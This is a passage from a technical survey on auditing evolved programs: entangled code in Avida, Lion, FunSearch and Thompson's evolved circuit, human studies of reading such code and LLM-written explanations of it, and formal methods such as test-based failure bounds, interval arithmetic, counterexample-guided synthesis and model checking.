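In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues measured how much the parts of an evolved program overlap. Unlike in ordinary GP, programs in their system, Avida, copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. A program gets more time by performing logic functions on strings of bits. The function rewarded with the most time is EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit.

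In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each in turn with an instruction that does nothing and found that 35 were essential to EQU. Of these, 22 were also needed for simpler functions and three for copying the program. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, though it could not copy itself.

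This program's history is stronger evidence of tangling than its shared code, because programmers also share code when they reuse subroutines on purpose. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND, one of the simplest functions, and had cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. It looked like a fault to repair, but when the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, the program lost EQU, its most valuable function.

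EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and the number of instructions it needed ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. These counts are minimums because switching off one instruction at a time misses any instruction that has a redundant copy, as happened in the program with the lowest count.

### Constants that only make sense together

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They used mutation without crossover and started from AdamW, a standard optimizer designed by people. Towards the end of their runs, about 70% of the statements in a program were redundant, and the system could remove these automatically. Written as formulas, the core of the program they selected was:

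```
m = 0.101g + 0.899v
new v = −0.109g + 1.109m
update = m / √(m²)
```

Here `g` is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the network's error rises, and `v` is a running average carried over from earlier steps.

The last line divides `m` by the square root of its own square, which gives 1 if `m` is positive and −1 if it is negative. This is a roundabout way to find the sign of a number. The second line is harder to explain, because it gives the gradient a weight of −0.109, as if it should count against itself. Substituting the first line into the second solves the puzzle:

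new v = −0.109g + 1.109 × (0.101g + 0.899v) ≈ 0.003g + 0.997v

So `v` is an ordinary running average that changes slowly. But neither 0.899 nor 1.109 can be understood or adjusted without considering the other. If someone raised 0.899 to 0.95, a change that looks harmless, the weight on the old `v` would become 1.109 × 0.95 ≈ 1.05, and `v` would tend to grow without limit.

Chen and colleagues rewrote the program in a cleaner form and named it Lion. It uses a sign function and updates the running average in a separate step, with a weight of 0.99 on the old value. Google has used Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

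Lion is short enough to read in a minute, but researchers took about a year to point out a limit on its behaviour. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), Lion's theory was not fully understood until recent studies. One of these, from 2024, showed that Lion in effect reduces the network's error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is a setting called weight decay. This limit follows from a few lines of the published code. At each step, Lion subtracts a small multiple of s + λw from a weight w, and s always lies between −1 and 1. If w is above 1/λ, then λw is above 1, so the sum is positive and the weight shrinks whatever s is. With λ = 0.5, for example, a weight above 2 always moves back towards 2.

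### A threshold that is not in the code

LLM-driven program evolution produces code that looks more like a programmer's, and FunSearch's developers said that its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested this claim on two of FunSearch's best-known programs. Both place items of different sizes into bins as the items arrive, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. They score each bin and choose the one with the highest score.

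The first program, c12, is a list of `if` statements, and Herrmann and Pallez could work out what it does from the code. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the program picks a tight fit. Otherwise it uses the first bin in which the item would leave more than 21 units. The lines for bins in between never affect the choice, because bins hold 150 units and no item is larger than 100, so an empty bin is always available and always scores higher. An item of 135 units would leave only 15 in an empty bin, and those lines would affect the choice.

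The second program, c14, is just a few lines long but much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin and then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list, so where an item goes depends partly on the order of the bins. Herrmann and Pallez write that after reaching this line, they could not work out what the program does from the code alone.

The researchers turned to experiments and compared the program's choices on 50,000 items with those of WorstFit, a standard rule that puts each item into the bin in use with the most space. The program usually opened a new bin when WorstFit would have left less than about 20 units of space, although no such threshold appears in the code. They point out that they would have had to study a black box in the same way. Their verbal description of the program also differs noticeably from what it does, so it cannot be used to bound the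 program's behavior.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds. On the kind of data for which c14 had evolved, the rule used 0.12% fewer bins than c14, and choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. Because the rule is simple, its weaknesses are easy to see. If all the items were very small, for instance, it would leave about 21 of each bin's 100 units empty and so need up to 1.27 times as many bins as necessary.

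They acknowledge that it may have helped to know in advance that a better solution than the standard one existed. They also describe only the experiments that succeeded, which makes finding the explanation look easier than it was. Case studies in general have a similar bias. Researchers choose programs that are short or well known and are more likely to publish analyses that worked, so nobody can tell from these cases how often such attempts fail.

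Experts had more success with the FunSearch programs in *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), which each construct an input on which a standard method performs badly. For a method that solves the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit into a limited space), FunSearch found an input with a badness score of 646.92, while a simpler search reached only 1.93. The program was compact, and the experts turned it into a general recipe for bad inputs, with a proved bound on how bad they get. Such a program only has to produce one object, which people can check directly. The proof applies to the experts' recipe, not to the program FunSearch wrote.

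### A circuit that used more than its wiring

All of these programs run on machines that carry out each instruction as defined. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes what can happen when evolution is free to exploit the machine itself. The experiment evolved hardware and did not use GP. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second and the circuit had no clock, so it had no obvious way to time a wave that lasts a thousandth of a second. The system tested every candidate on the real chip, and after about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked without visible errors.

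Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then ran a program that fixed a random cell's output at 0 or 1, scored the circuit again and kept the change if the score did not drop. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of these 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing the value of one of them made the circuit perform much worse, although no other cell used that value. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made errors when the chip was about 12 °C warmer or 8 °C cooler than usual, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

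An auditor who relied on the wiring diagram would have deleted cells that the circuit needed. Tracing connections is an exact way to remove unused instructions from a linear program because those instructions can affect one another only through registers. The cells on the chip could also interact in ways the diagram did not show.

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later found that the circuit responds to the length of each input pulse, but only after the pulse has ended. The circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse. It stays inactive until the pulse ends, then gives the right answer within another 200 billionths of a second. Measurements of power use and of signals inside the chip also showed no activity during the pulse. The circuit did not work when they simulated it or when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

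Thompson and Layzell could explain much of what happens after a pulse. Part of the circuit starts to oscillate differently depending on the pulse's length, and the rest turns that difference into a steady output. The cells with no path to the output lie along the route of these signals, where exact delays are crucial, and holding the cells' values constant probably changes the delays. But they never found out how the inactive circuit retains the length of the pulse. Their best guess was that a tiny stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away.

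Thompson and Layzell nevertheless concluded that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving suddenly after working for a long time, as some circuits do, because every pulse forces it back into the same stable state. The brief tests used during evolution would not reveal such a failure. Their conclusion did not require knowing how the circuit measures time, but it does not extend to other temperatures or other chips.

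## Studies of people reading evolved programs

Most papers that call an evolved program interpretable measure only its size. A few groups have shown people evolved code, or something close to it, and recorded what they could do with it or how they felt about it.

### What makes a formula hard to work out

The most direct study is *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), in which Marco Virgolin's group surveyed 334 people about randomly generated formulas. In some questions, respondents had to work out what a formula returns for given inputs. In others, they had to work out how it behaves when one part of it varies over some interval. These questions test what the interpretability literature calls simulatability (whether a person can carry out the calculation) and decomposability (whether a person can say what a part does).

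The group then fitted a linear model to the answers. Higher scores mean formulas that people handle better:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the size of the formula in nodes, n is the number of operations, f is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines and logarithms), and c is the length of the longest chain of such operations applied directly to one another.

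Adding `+ x` to a formula adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Turning `sin(x)` into `log(sin(x))` adds only one node, but it raises all four counts by one and lowers the score by 8.6 points, as much as nine or ten additions. A plain node count ranks the two changes in the opposite order, because the addition adds twice as many nodes as the logarithm.

The group used the score inside GP as a second objective alongside accuracy. On 13 test problems, at the same level of trade-off, the resulting formulas were either as accurate as those from runs that minimised size or significantly more accurate.

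The model has no term for entangled code. For example, evolution left the running average in Lion, an evolved optimizer, as `−0.109g + 1.109 × (0.101g + 0.899v)`. This formula has 13 nodes and six operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 73.5, well above `log(sin(x))`. Raising 0.899 to 0.95 makes the average tend to grow without limit but doesn't change the score. The survey was very unlikely to reveal the effect of entanglement because its formulas were random, so selection had never fitted their parts to one another. The formulas also had no loops or assignments, so participants never had to explain anything like `INDEX = M1`.

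### Letting the reader steer the search

One formula for everybody also ignores differences between readers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, therefore let each user's own judgements guide the run. While GP evolves formulas in the background, the system repeats these steps:

1. It shows the user two formulas from the run, and the user clicks on the more interpretable one.
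2. It adjusts a small neural network so that the network's scores agree better with the user's choice.
3. GP uses the network's scores as its second objective, next to accuracy.
4. For the next question, the system picks formulas whose scores the network is least sure of.

The network's only inputs are six counts for each formula: the four from the survey model, the number of constants and the number of different variables. Before the first click, it trains on scores from the survey model.

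Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden used the system on data about house prices in Boston and credit approval in Germany, in runs of about ten minutes. Virgolin and colleagues then compared how the students' networks ranked about 9,000 formulas, using a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for unrelated ones. The average distance was 0.13 between two students, about 0.2 between a student and the survey model, and 0.25 between a student and plain size. Students therefore agreed with one another more than with either standard measure on average, though some pairs disagreed much more. Part of that agreement may arise because every network took the same six counts as input.

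At the end of a run, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones evolved using the survey model or size, without knowing which were which. They showed little preference between simple formulas. Among more complex ones, they preferred those from their own runs by 10% to 20% in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, on the credit data, they preferred formulas evolved using size by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues call the preference for the students' own runs "only marginal".

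The students' choices also measure preference rather than understanding. The researchers didn't tell the students what the variables stood for or ask them to work out what any formula meant. One formula from the middle of a student-guided run was `(x12 / x12) * (x12 + x12 - x5)`, which starts by multiplying by one. Another added x8 and subtracted it again a few symbols later. This second formula had an error of 18.43 on the training data and 37.53 on new data. A student could click on either formula without noticing the redundant terms or the higher error on new data.

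A second trial had worse results. In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024), Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues replaced the hand-picked counts with a more general description of a tree, so that the system could handle other kinds of program. In a blind test, 42 students on average preferred formulas that had evolved without their feedback. Nadizar and colleagues report this as a negative result and note that the students, who were unpaid and not experts in the subject, gave barely 50 judgements per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier study. Students who gave many judgements tended to prefer the formulas evolved with their feedback. More feedback may therefore help, although students who gave more of it may simply have been more invested in the result.

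In the same paper's simulations with artificial users, the user's idea of interpretability affected the accuracy of the formulas the search found. Accuracy on new data differed significantly in 7 of 10 comparisons. Some readers would therefore have to give up more accuracy than others to get a program they find interpretable.

### Questions a maintainer would ask

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested comprehension more strictly in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, which examined bug fixes by GenProg, a tool that evolves changes to existing C programs. They took 32 real bugs from software such as PHP and Python, and showed each participant 23 excerpts of 50 lines. Some excerpts contained the original bug, some a developer's fix and some a fix by GenProg. Participants answered the kinds of questions that other researchers had observed programmers asking during maintenance, such as what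 value a variable has on a given line, or what conditions must hold for the program to reach that line.

A program wrote documentation for some of the evolved fixes. It worked through the code with symbols in place of values and printed statements of the form "If X, do Y instead of Z", so the documentation described what a fix did but not why. The developers' fixes came with whatever message the developer had left.

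The study counted results from only the 102 of 157 participants who did well enough. The questions were hard, with the 41 students among the participants averaging 53.8%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of fix, but the time people took to reach a correct answer did. Compared with the original buggy code, they took 20.9% longer on developers' fixes that had lasted and 10.6% less time on documented evolved fixes.

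This is encouraging, but the documentation may explain the result. Fry and colleagues did not test it with the developers' fixes, because they wanted to compare a fully automatic process with a fully manual one. A program evolved from scratch also offers a reader much less help than an evolved fix, which is a small change to code that people wrote, with names and structure they chose.

Fry and colleagues also looked for features of the code that predict correct answers. They needed 17 features to account for 90% of the variation in the data, and a model based on code features predicted with 73% accuracy whether a participant would answer correctly. The number of comments was a poor predictor, so they concluded that what a comment says must matter.

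### Explanations from a language model

A program generated that documentation from the code by fixed rules. A large language model writes far more readable prose, but nothing guarantees that the prose matches the code. *EvoSpeak* uses ChatGPT 4.0 to explain evolved rules for scheduling jobs in a factory. Others had already used language models to interpret evolved programs. EvoSpeak also has the model write the starting population, based on good rules from earlier runs.

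The paper says it will assess the explanations for clarity, fidelity to the underlying logic and usefulness, but it gives only one example. No reader tried to use that explanation, and nobody checked it against what the rules do. The paper's measurements are of the schedules, which were significantly better than those of ordinary GP in three of six single-objective tests. The starting rules that the model wrote tended to be longer and more complex than random ones, even though the system was meant to make rules easier to follow.

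Anyone can check the printed example by hand, because the rules appear beside the explanations. One rule multiplies three quantities, which together use only six inputs: the transport time (`TRANT`), the processing times of this operation (`PT`) and the next (`NPT`), the number of operations the job still needs (`NOR`), and the number of operations (`NIQ`) and amount of work (`WIQ`) in the machine's queue.

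ChatGPT's explanation puts this rule under "Slack and Due Date-Based Scheduling" and describes it as one that "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The rule does use transport time, but it doesn't use slack, the time a job has to spare before its deadline. The system has two inputs for slack, `SLACK` and `rDD` (the time left until the due date), and the rule uses neither. A one-minute test would have revealed the mistake, because changing a job's deadline doesn't change the rule's output.

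A second rule in the example multiplies `(Min NPT W)` by `(- NIQ NIQ)` in two places. The product is always zero, so the job's weight, `W`, has no effect in either place. The explanation says that the rule "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work" and does not mention the zeros.

The shortest rule, `(- MWT W)`, subtracts the job's weight (`W`) from the machine's waiting time (`MWT`). The explanation given is that it "prioritizes jobs on machines with higher idle time". A flexible job shop needs one rule to choose a machine for an operation and another to choose the next operation for a free machine. When the scheduler is choosing a machine, only `MWT` affects the choice, because the job is the same whichever machine it picks. When it is choosing the next operation, the machine is fixed, so only `W` matters. The explanation can therefore be right only if the rule is used to choose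 machines, and a reader can't tell from its three symbols whether it is.

Language models have become much better at reading code since ChatGPT 4.0, and a current one would probably not invent a slack term. Entangled code is harder for a different reason. An explanation of code that people write can usually rely on names and familiar patterns, but in evolved code a variable may cancel out, and a familiar pattern may lack the property that made it worth copying. Calling the evolved binary search "a binary search with a redundant assignment" is mostly correct, but it could lead a reader to delete the line that makes the program work. A line-by-line account is no safer. "If the key is larger, set `INDEX` to `M1`" is true, but it omits the rounding and the number of passes, which are the reasons the line matters.

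An explanation is useful to an auditor if it makes a prediction that a test could prove wrong. "This rule uses slack" and "this assignment can be removed" both do. *EvoSpeak* acknowledges that the language model's explanations may contain inaccuracies, but recommends them for building trust in areas like healthcare scheduling. Trusting an untested explanation could make an audit worse.

### Watching a search instead of reading a program

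When a language model writes the changes, each new program comes with a description of the idea behind it. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students about what they would need to follow such a search. Each explored a finished run of about 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing system. They could not tell from the raw code and scores what strategy a program was using. One said there was lots of information, "but none of it helps me understand". The interface included short descriptions of each change, and two participants found these the most helpful information on the screen, but they were easy to miss. A co-author with long experience of the system had started copying code into ChatGPT and asking what the idea was.

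EvoMaestro, the system they then built, draws the search as a family tree, summarises the strategies tried so far, and includes a chat assistant that explains code and attaches notes to individual lines. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs or stop one from producing offspring.

Twelve people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, used both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's interface, with a different task in each. The order of systems and tasks varied between participants. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 to 7:

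| What participants rated | EvoMaestro (median) | ShinkaEvolve (median) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps me complete my tasks | 7 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Information is clearly organised | 7 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Helps me find abnormal or special code | 7 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Helps me compare solutions | 6 | 5 | 0.49 |
| Shows how the population evolves | 6 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Shows the algorithm each program uses | 6 | 5 | 0.37 |

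The effect size is Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of one rating from each system, it is the share in which EvoMaestro scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. All these differences were statistically significant. Median overall workload also fell, from 4.25 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale, and frustration fell the most. Participants' ratings of their own success at the tasks did not change.

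These figures mostly describe how well people felt they could follow the search. The last item in the table, which is the closest to understanding a single program, had the smallest effect of the eight compared. Participants rated the chat assistant highest of any feature, with a median of 7, for helping them understand code they would have struggled with alone. But nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly, and Liang and colleagues warn that the explanations "may be plausible yet incorrect".

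The study came close to testing how well people can find programs that exploit weaknesses in the scoring function, which an auditor would care about. Participants had 15 minutes to look for such programs and do three other tasks, but Liang and colleagues do not report how many the participants found.

A longer demonstration gives one example of someone using an explanation well. The co-author spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving a program to route network traffic. According to the system's summary, successful programs adapted the number of attempts they made, which led the co-author to wonder whether they were using all of the 50 seconds they were allowed. The longest recorded running time was 20 seconds. The co-author told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

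### Right answers about faulty code

The largest group of participants in these studies read random formulas, and the people who read evolved formulas were students. The 2021 system limited formulas to 25 nodes because, according to Virgolin and colleagues, larger ones quickly become incomprehensible. One of Langdon's multiplexer programs had 111 nodes of effective code. Ratings of an interface by twelve people cannot establish much about how an expert would cope with a program like that.

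The content of the questions is also a problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. Fry and colleagues print one of GenProg's fixes, for a bug in how PHP compares two strings. The fix changes a different function, which trims unwanted characters such as spaces from the ends of a string. The original code shortens the string by one character for each unwanted character it finds at the end. The evolved version shortens it by a single character and then runs a loop that does nothing. Going by the printed code, a string that ends in three spaces would lose only one of them, and "abc" would become "ab". The fix still passed PHP's 8,471 regression tests.

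The automatic documentation accurately describes this change as "Do set len = len - 1". Participants did 6.05% better on questions about this version than on the same questions about the original code, and 0.25% worse on questions about the developer's fix. A reader who is asked for the value of `len` can answer correctly without noticing that the function no longer trims properly.

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* comes closer to testing whether people notice incorrect fixes. It proposes showing generated fixes to programmers as hints, arguing that they can still judge whether a fix is correct. In its experiment, 95 people debugged real programs. Good generated fixes helped them, but those given poor ones did worse than people told only where the bug was.

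## Proofs and bounds on what an evolved program can do

Readers can miss faults in evolved code, so it would help if an auditor could bound a program's behaviour without understanding it. Two theorems seem to rule this out.

### What no algorithm can decide

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever returns a negative number. To find out whether some program P finishes on a given input, write a program Q that runs P on that input, ignores the result and returns −1. Q returns a negative number exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input, but Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs.

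Some questions about programs without loops are undecidable too. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are equal for every real x if they may contain ordinary arithmetic, sines, exponentials, absolute values, π and the logarithm of 2. Systems that evolve equations often use functions like these.

But both theorems are about a checker that must give the right answer every time. An auditor has only one program to check and can reject it if the checker reaches no answer. Many evolved programs are also easier to check than the general case. A program without loops always finishes, and one with few possible inputs can be tested on all of them, as Langdon's multiplexer programs were on their 64. When there are too many inputs to try, a loop-free program on machine integers can still be expressed as a finite logical formula, which a solver can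 often decide.

### How much a clean test record proves

The easiest bound to obtain comes from testing. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the cases it will meet in use, and a tester draws n cases independently from the same conditions. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on the code, so it applies equally to a tree of 50,000 nodes and to one line of arithmetic.

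This limit on the failure rate is weak if failures have to be rare. A program that is wrong on 0.04% of cases, like the evolved search programs that each missed a single key, has about a 67% chance (0.9996^1,000) of passing 1,000 tests. Lowering the limit to 0.04% takes 7,500 tests with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

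The tests must also not have been used to choose the program. Suppose a final population contains 1,000 programs, each wrong on 2% of cases. Each has about a 0.23% chance of passing 300 tests, so two or three will probably pass them all. The formula would put their failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 2%. For the same reason, a perfect score on the fitness cases does not establish this bound.

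*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) evolves solvers for logic problems. Each new version has to compile, solve 115 trivial formulas and pass a fuller correctness check before the system measures its performance. These checks filter out many broken solvers but slow the search. An auditor who wants a failure rate for the final solver still needs tests that the search did not use.

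A failure-rate bound based on tests holds only under the conditions tested. A search program that misses one key per array fails more often on short arrays than on long ones, so a limit from tests on long arrays does not hold for short ones. Changed conditions can also expose faults whose effects had not reached the output before, a phenomenon called failed disruption propagation. The bound limits how often a program fails, but not how severe a failure can be.

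### Running a program on whole ranges

Interval arithmetic can limit how bad an output gets, and it gives a proof instead of a probability. It runs a program once on ranges of values, using rules such as these:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

Take `1 + ((x + 1) * x)`, the winner of the small hand-worked run, with x between −1 and 1:

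1. `x + 1` lies in [0, 2].
2. For `(x + 1) * x`, the four products are 0, 0, −2 and 2, so the result lies in [−2, 2].
3. Adding 1 gives [−1, 3].

The true range is 0.75 to 3. The computed range always contains the true one if the software rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. The computed range is too wide here because step 2 allows `x + 1` to be 2 while x is −1, which cannot happen.

Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, explain that interval arithmetic does not track dependencies between occurrences of the same variable. For x in [0, 1], it computes `x - x` as [−1, 1] instead of 0. An expression that adds ten copies of `(x - x)` to x never leaves [0, 1], but the computed bound is [−10, 11]. In a denominator, such terms can eliminate the upper bound. The value of `1 / (2 + (x - x) + (x - x))` is always 0.5, but the computed range of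 the denominator is [0, 4], which includes zero, so the calculation yields no upper limit. Semantic introns such as `x - x` therefore hinder an audit even if nobody tries to read the code.

One remedy is to simplify the program first, using rules that hold for every input. Data-relative simplification is unsuitable because the bound would then apply to a different program. Replacing `x - x` with 0 solves the problem in both examples. Rewriting an expression so that each variable appears only once also helps. The winning expression equals (x + 0.5)² + 0.75. Since x + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], its square lies in [0, 2.25], and adding 0.75 gives the exact range, [0.75, 3].

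Another remedy is to split the input range, compute a bound for each piece and combine the results. For x plus ten copies of `(x - x)`, ten equal pieces give [−1, 2] and a hundred give [−0.1, 1.1]. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs, since cutting each of five inputs into a hundred pieces makes 10 billion boxes. Software can reduce it by splitting only the boxes whose bounds are still too wide.

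Affine arithmetic avoids some of this work. It writes x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, and carries e through the calculation, so that `x - x` cancels. It handles sums exactly but has to approximate most products.

### Equations that must keep their shape

Kronberger's group put interval arithmetic inside the search. The user gives a range for each input and states how the equation must behave over those ranges. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) lists the usual requirements: the output must be positive or negative, stay between two limits, or always rise or fall with a particular input. In Kronberger and colleagues' version of tree GP, the system scores each new equation as follows:

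1. It works out the derivatives it needs. An equation rises with x if its derivative with respect to x is never negative.
2. It computes ranges for the output and the derivatives with interval arithmetic.
3. If any range extends past its limit, the equation gets the worst possible score.
4. Otherwise, the score is the equation's error on the data.

The check may reject an equation that meets every requirement. Suppose the output must rise with x for x in [0, 1], and the candidate is `x + (x * x - x * x)`. This simplifies to x, which does rise. But its derivative is written as `1 + ((x + x) - (x + x))`, and interval arithmetic computes its range as [−1, 3], which includes negative values, so the check rejects the candidate. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) notes that an overestimated range can keep the system from recognising a valid model.

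Kronberger and colleagues tested the approach on 19 known formulas from physics and engineering and on four sets of real measurements, with 30 runs for each. They evaluated every final equation at a million random points. Without the constraints, no method met the requirements in every run, and even a little noise in the data made violations more likely. With the constraints, all three evolutionary methods met the requirements with few exceptions. The evolved trees had at most 50 nodes. A rival method that fits polynomials under the same constraints had lower errors, but its models often had more than a thousand terms.

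Enforcing the constraints made tree GP take about five times as long. On 27 of 42 datasets (the 19 formulas with and without noise, plus the real data), tree GP had a lower error on test data without the constraints, although the team had hoped that the extra knowledge would improve predictions. With the constraints, the typical error rose from 7.2% to 10.0% of the variance for one friction coefficient, and from 8.4% to 34% for the stress in heated aluminium. Kronberger and colleagues do not know the main cause, but one possible cause is that loose bounds led the algorithm to reject valid equations.

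The constraints clearly helped outside the range of the training data. Many of the unconstrained friction equations grew towards infinity at temperatures near zero, while the constrained ones kept falling or stayed level with rising temperature, as the engineers expected.

### Learning from counterexamples

*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a general loop in which a solver checks the programs that a search proposes. The search finds a program that works on a few inputs, and the solver then looks for any permitted input on which the program breaks its specification. If none exists, the program is proved correct for all permitted inputs. Otherwise, the failing input is added to the test inputs and the search continues.

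Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan developed this approach in 2017 as counterexample-driven GP. A few years earlier, Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, had described a version for short programs without loops. One of their tasks was to find the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, without the sum overflowing. The search proposed three programs in turn. This table shows what each returns when numbers have 8 bits and so wrap around at 256:

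| Program | Result for 200 and 100 | Result for 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of X + Y | 22 | 4 |
| Half of X plus half of Y | 150 | 3 |
| (X and Y) plus half of (X xor Y) | 150 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 150 | 4 |

The solver refuted the first program with a pair of large inputs and the second with a pair of odd ones. It proved the third, which has four instructions, correct. That program works because `X and Y` keeps the 1s that both numbers have, and `X xor Y` keeps the 1s that only one has. Each shared 1 adds its full value to the average, and each unshared 1 adds half. A reader may need a while to see this, but the proof doesn't depend on the reader's understanding.

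The proof covers every pair of inputs of the chosen width, and Katz and Peled write that the solver can easily handle 128-bit variables. They still run candidates on the collected counterexamples first, because this is faster than calling the solver and gives the search a smoother score. They do not report how often their runs succeed.

In 2019, Błądek and Krawiec applied the method to equations, with requirements such as symmetry that the interval arithmetic in Kronberger's system did not cover. According to Kronberger and colleagues, that work found that ordinary GP was very unlikely to satisfy the requirements by itself. Kronberger and colleagues also found the work's three test problems easy to solve with their own method, so results on those problems are weak evidence about harder ones.

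### Controllers with a proof attached

Engineers who design controllers face a harder problem, because a controller acts repeatedly on a machine whose state keeps changing. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve each controller together with a second expression, V, whose only purpose is to make a proof possible. In the simplest case, V must meet three conditions:

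- V is zero or negative in every state where the machine may start.
- V is positive everywhere on the edge of the safe region.
- V keeps falling, at no less than a fixed rate, until the machine reaches its goal.

We can then prove, without understanding how the controller works, that the machine cannot leave the safe region, because V would have to rise for it to do so. We can also prove that the machine must eventually reach its goal, because V cannot keep falling forever within a bounded region.

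The system uses a solver called dReal to check whether any state breaks these conditions. Questions of this kind are undecidable in general, so dReal solves a slightly loosened version. If it finds no violation, the proof is sound, but a violation it reports may be a state that only comes close to breaking the conditions. The system adds the states that dReal finds to its tests, as in the averaging example.

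In *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020) evolved a controller that makes a simulated car move to the left within one second. It had to work from every starting state in a given range and under any disturbance up to a given size. GP scored the candidates on seven simulated drives. A separate tool then calculated, for each moment, a region containing every state the car could be in. If part of the final region lay outside the goal, the system traced it back to a starting state, and a drive from that state replaced the oldest of the seven. Most of the ten runs produced a controller proved to meet the goal after around three such rounds, though one needed 20. The part of the controller that corrects the car's course consists of eight numbers, some of which vary with time.

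### Checking every state

Model checking suits programs that run side by side and never stop. A model checker explores every state a finite system can reach. Katz and Peled used one to score evolved solutions to the mutual exclusion problem, in which two processes share a resource. The processes must never use the resource at the same time, and a process that wants it must eventually get it.

Each requirement is scored on four levels, because a plain pass or fail would give evolution little to work with. A program is at the lowest level if none of its runs meet the requirement, and at the second if some do. At the third level, a run can fail only if it misses infinitely many chances to succeed. At the highest, every run meets the requirement. Each search started with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds. It used mutation but not crossover, and slightly penalized longer programs.

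The search found a program of seven lines that resembles Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution from the 1960s. After Katz and Peled added some building blocks, it also found one that they consider simpler in some ways than Peterson's, the standard textbook solution:

```
A[me] = 1
turn = me
while (A[other] != not1(turn)) { }
(use the resource)
A[me] = 0
```

Here `me` and `other` are the numbers of the two processes, 0 and 1. A process sets the flag `A[me]` to request the resource. The operator `not1` flips a bit in process 1 and does nothing in process 0.

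The third line looks wrong because it compares a flag with a turn, two bits that mean different things. In the same notation, Peterson's algorithm makes process 0 wait while `A[1]` is 1 and `turn` is 0. The evolved line also makes it wait if `A[1]` is 0 and `turn` is 1. This does no harm, because the other lines prevent that combination from occurring while process 0 is at that line. The code is therefore entangled, but the model checker can verify it without this reasoning. Two processes with six possible positions each and three shared bits have at most 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 states, and the checker can visit them all.

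Model checking works only while the number of states is manageable. Katz and Peled point out that most programming problems come in unlimited sizes, such as sorting a list of any length, and that model checking is undecidable for programs with an arbitrary number of processes. For such problems, they check many particular sizes and settings and keep the ones on which a candidate program fails, which is strong testing but not a proof.

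α-core, a published protocol for coordinating processes, contained an error. GP first evolved an arrangement of processes that made the protocol fail, then evolved a correction to a single line. That line had reduced a counter whenever the counter was above zero, and the corrected version reduces it only if the sender of a message belongs to a particular set.

### Making proof part of the score

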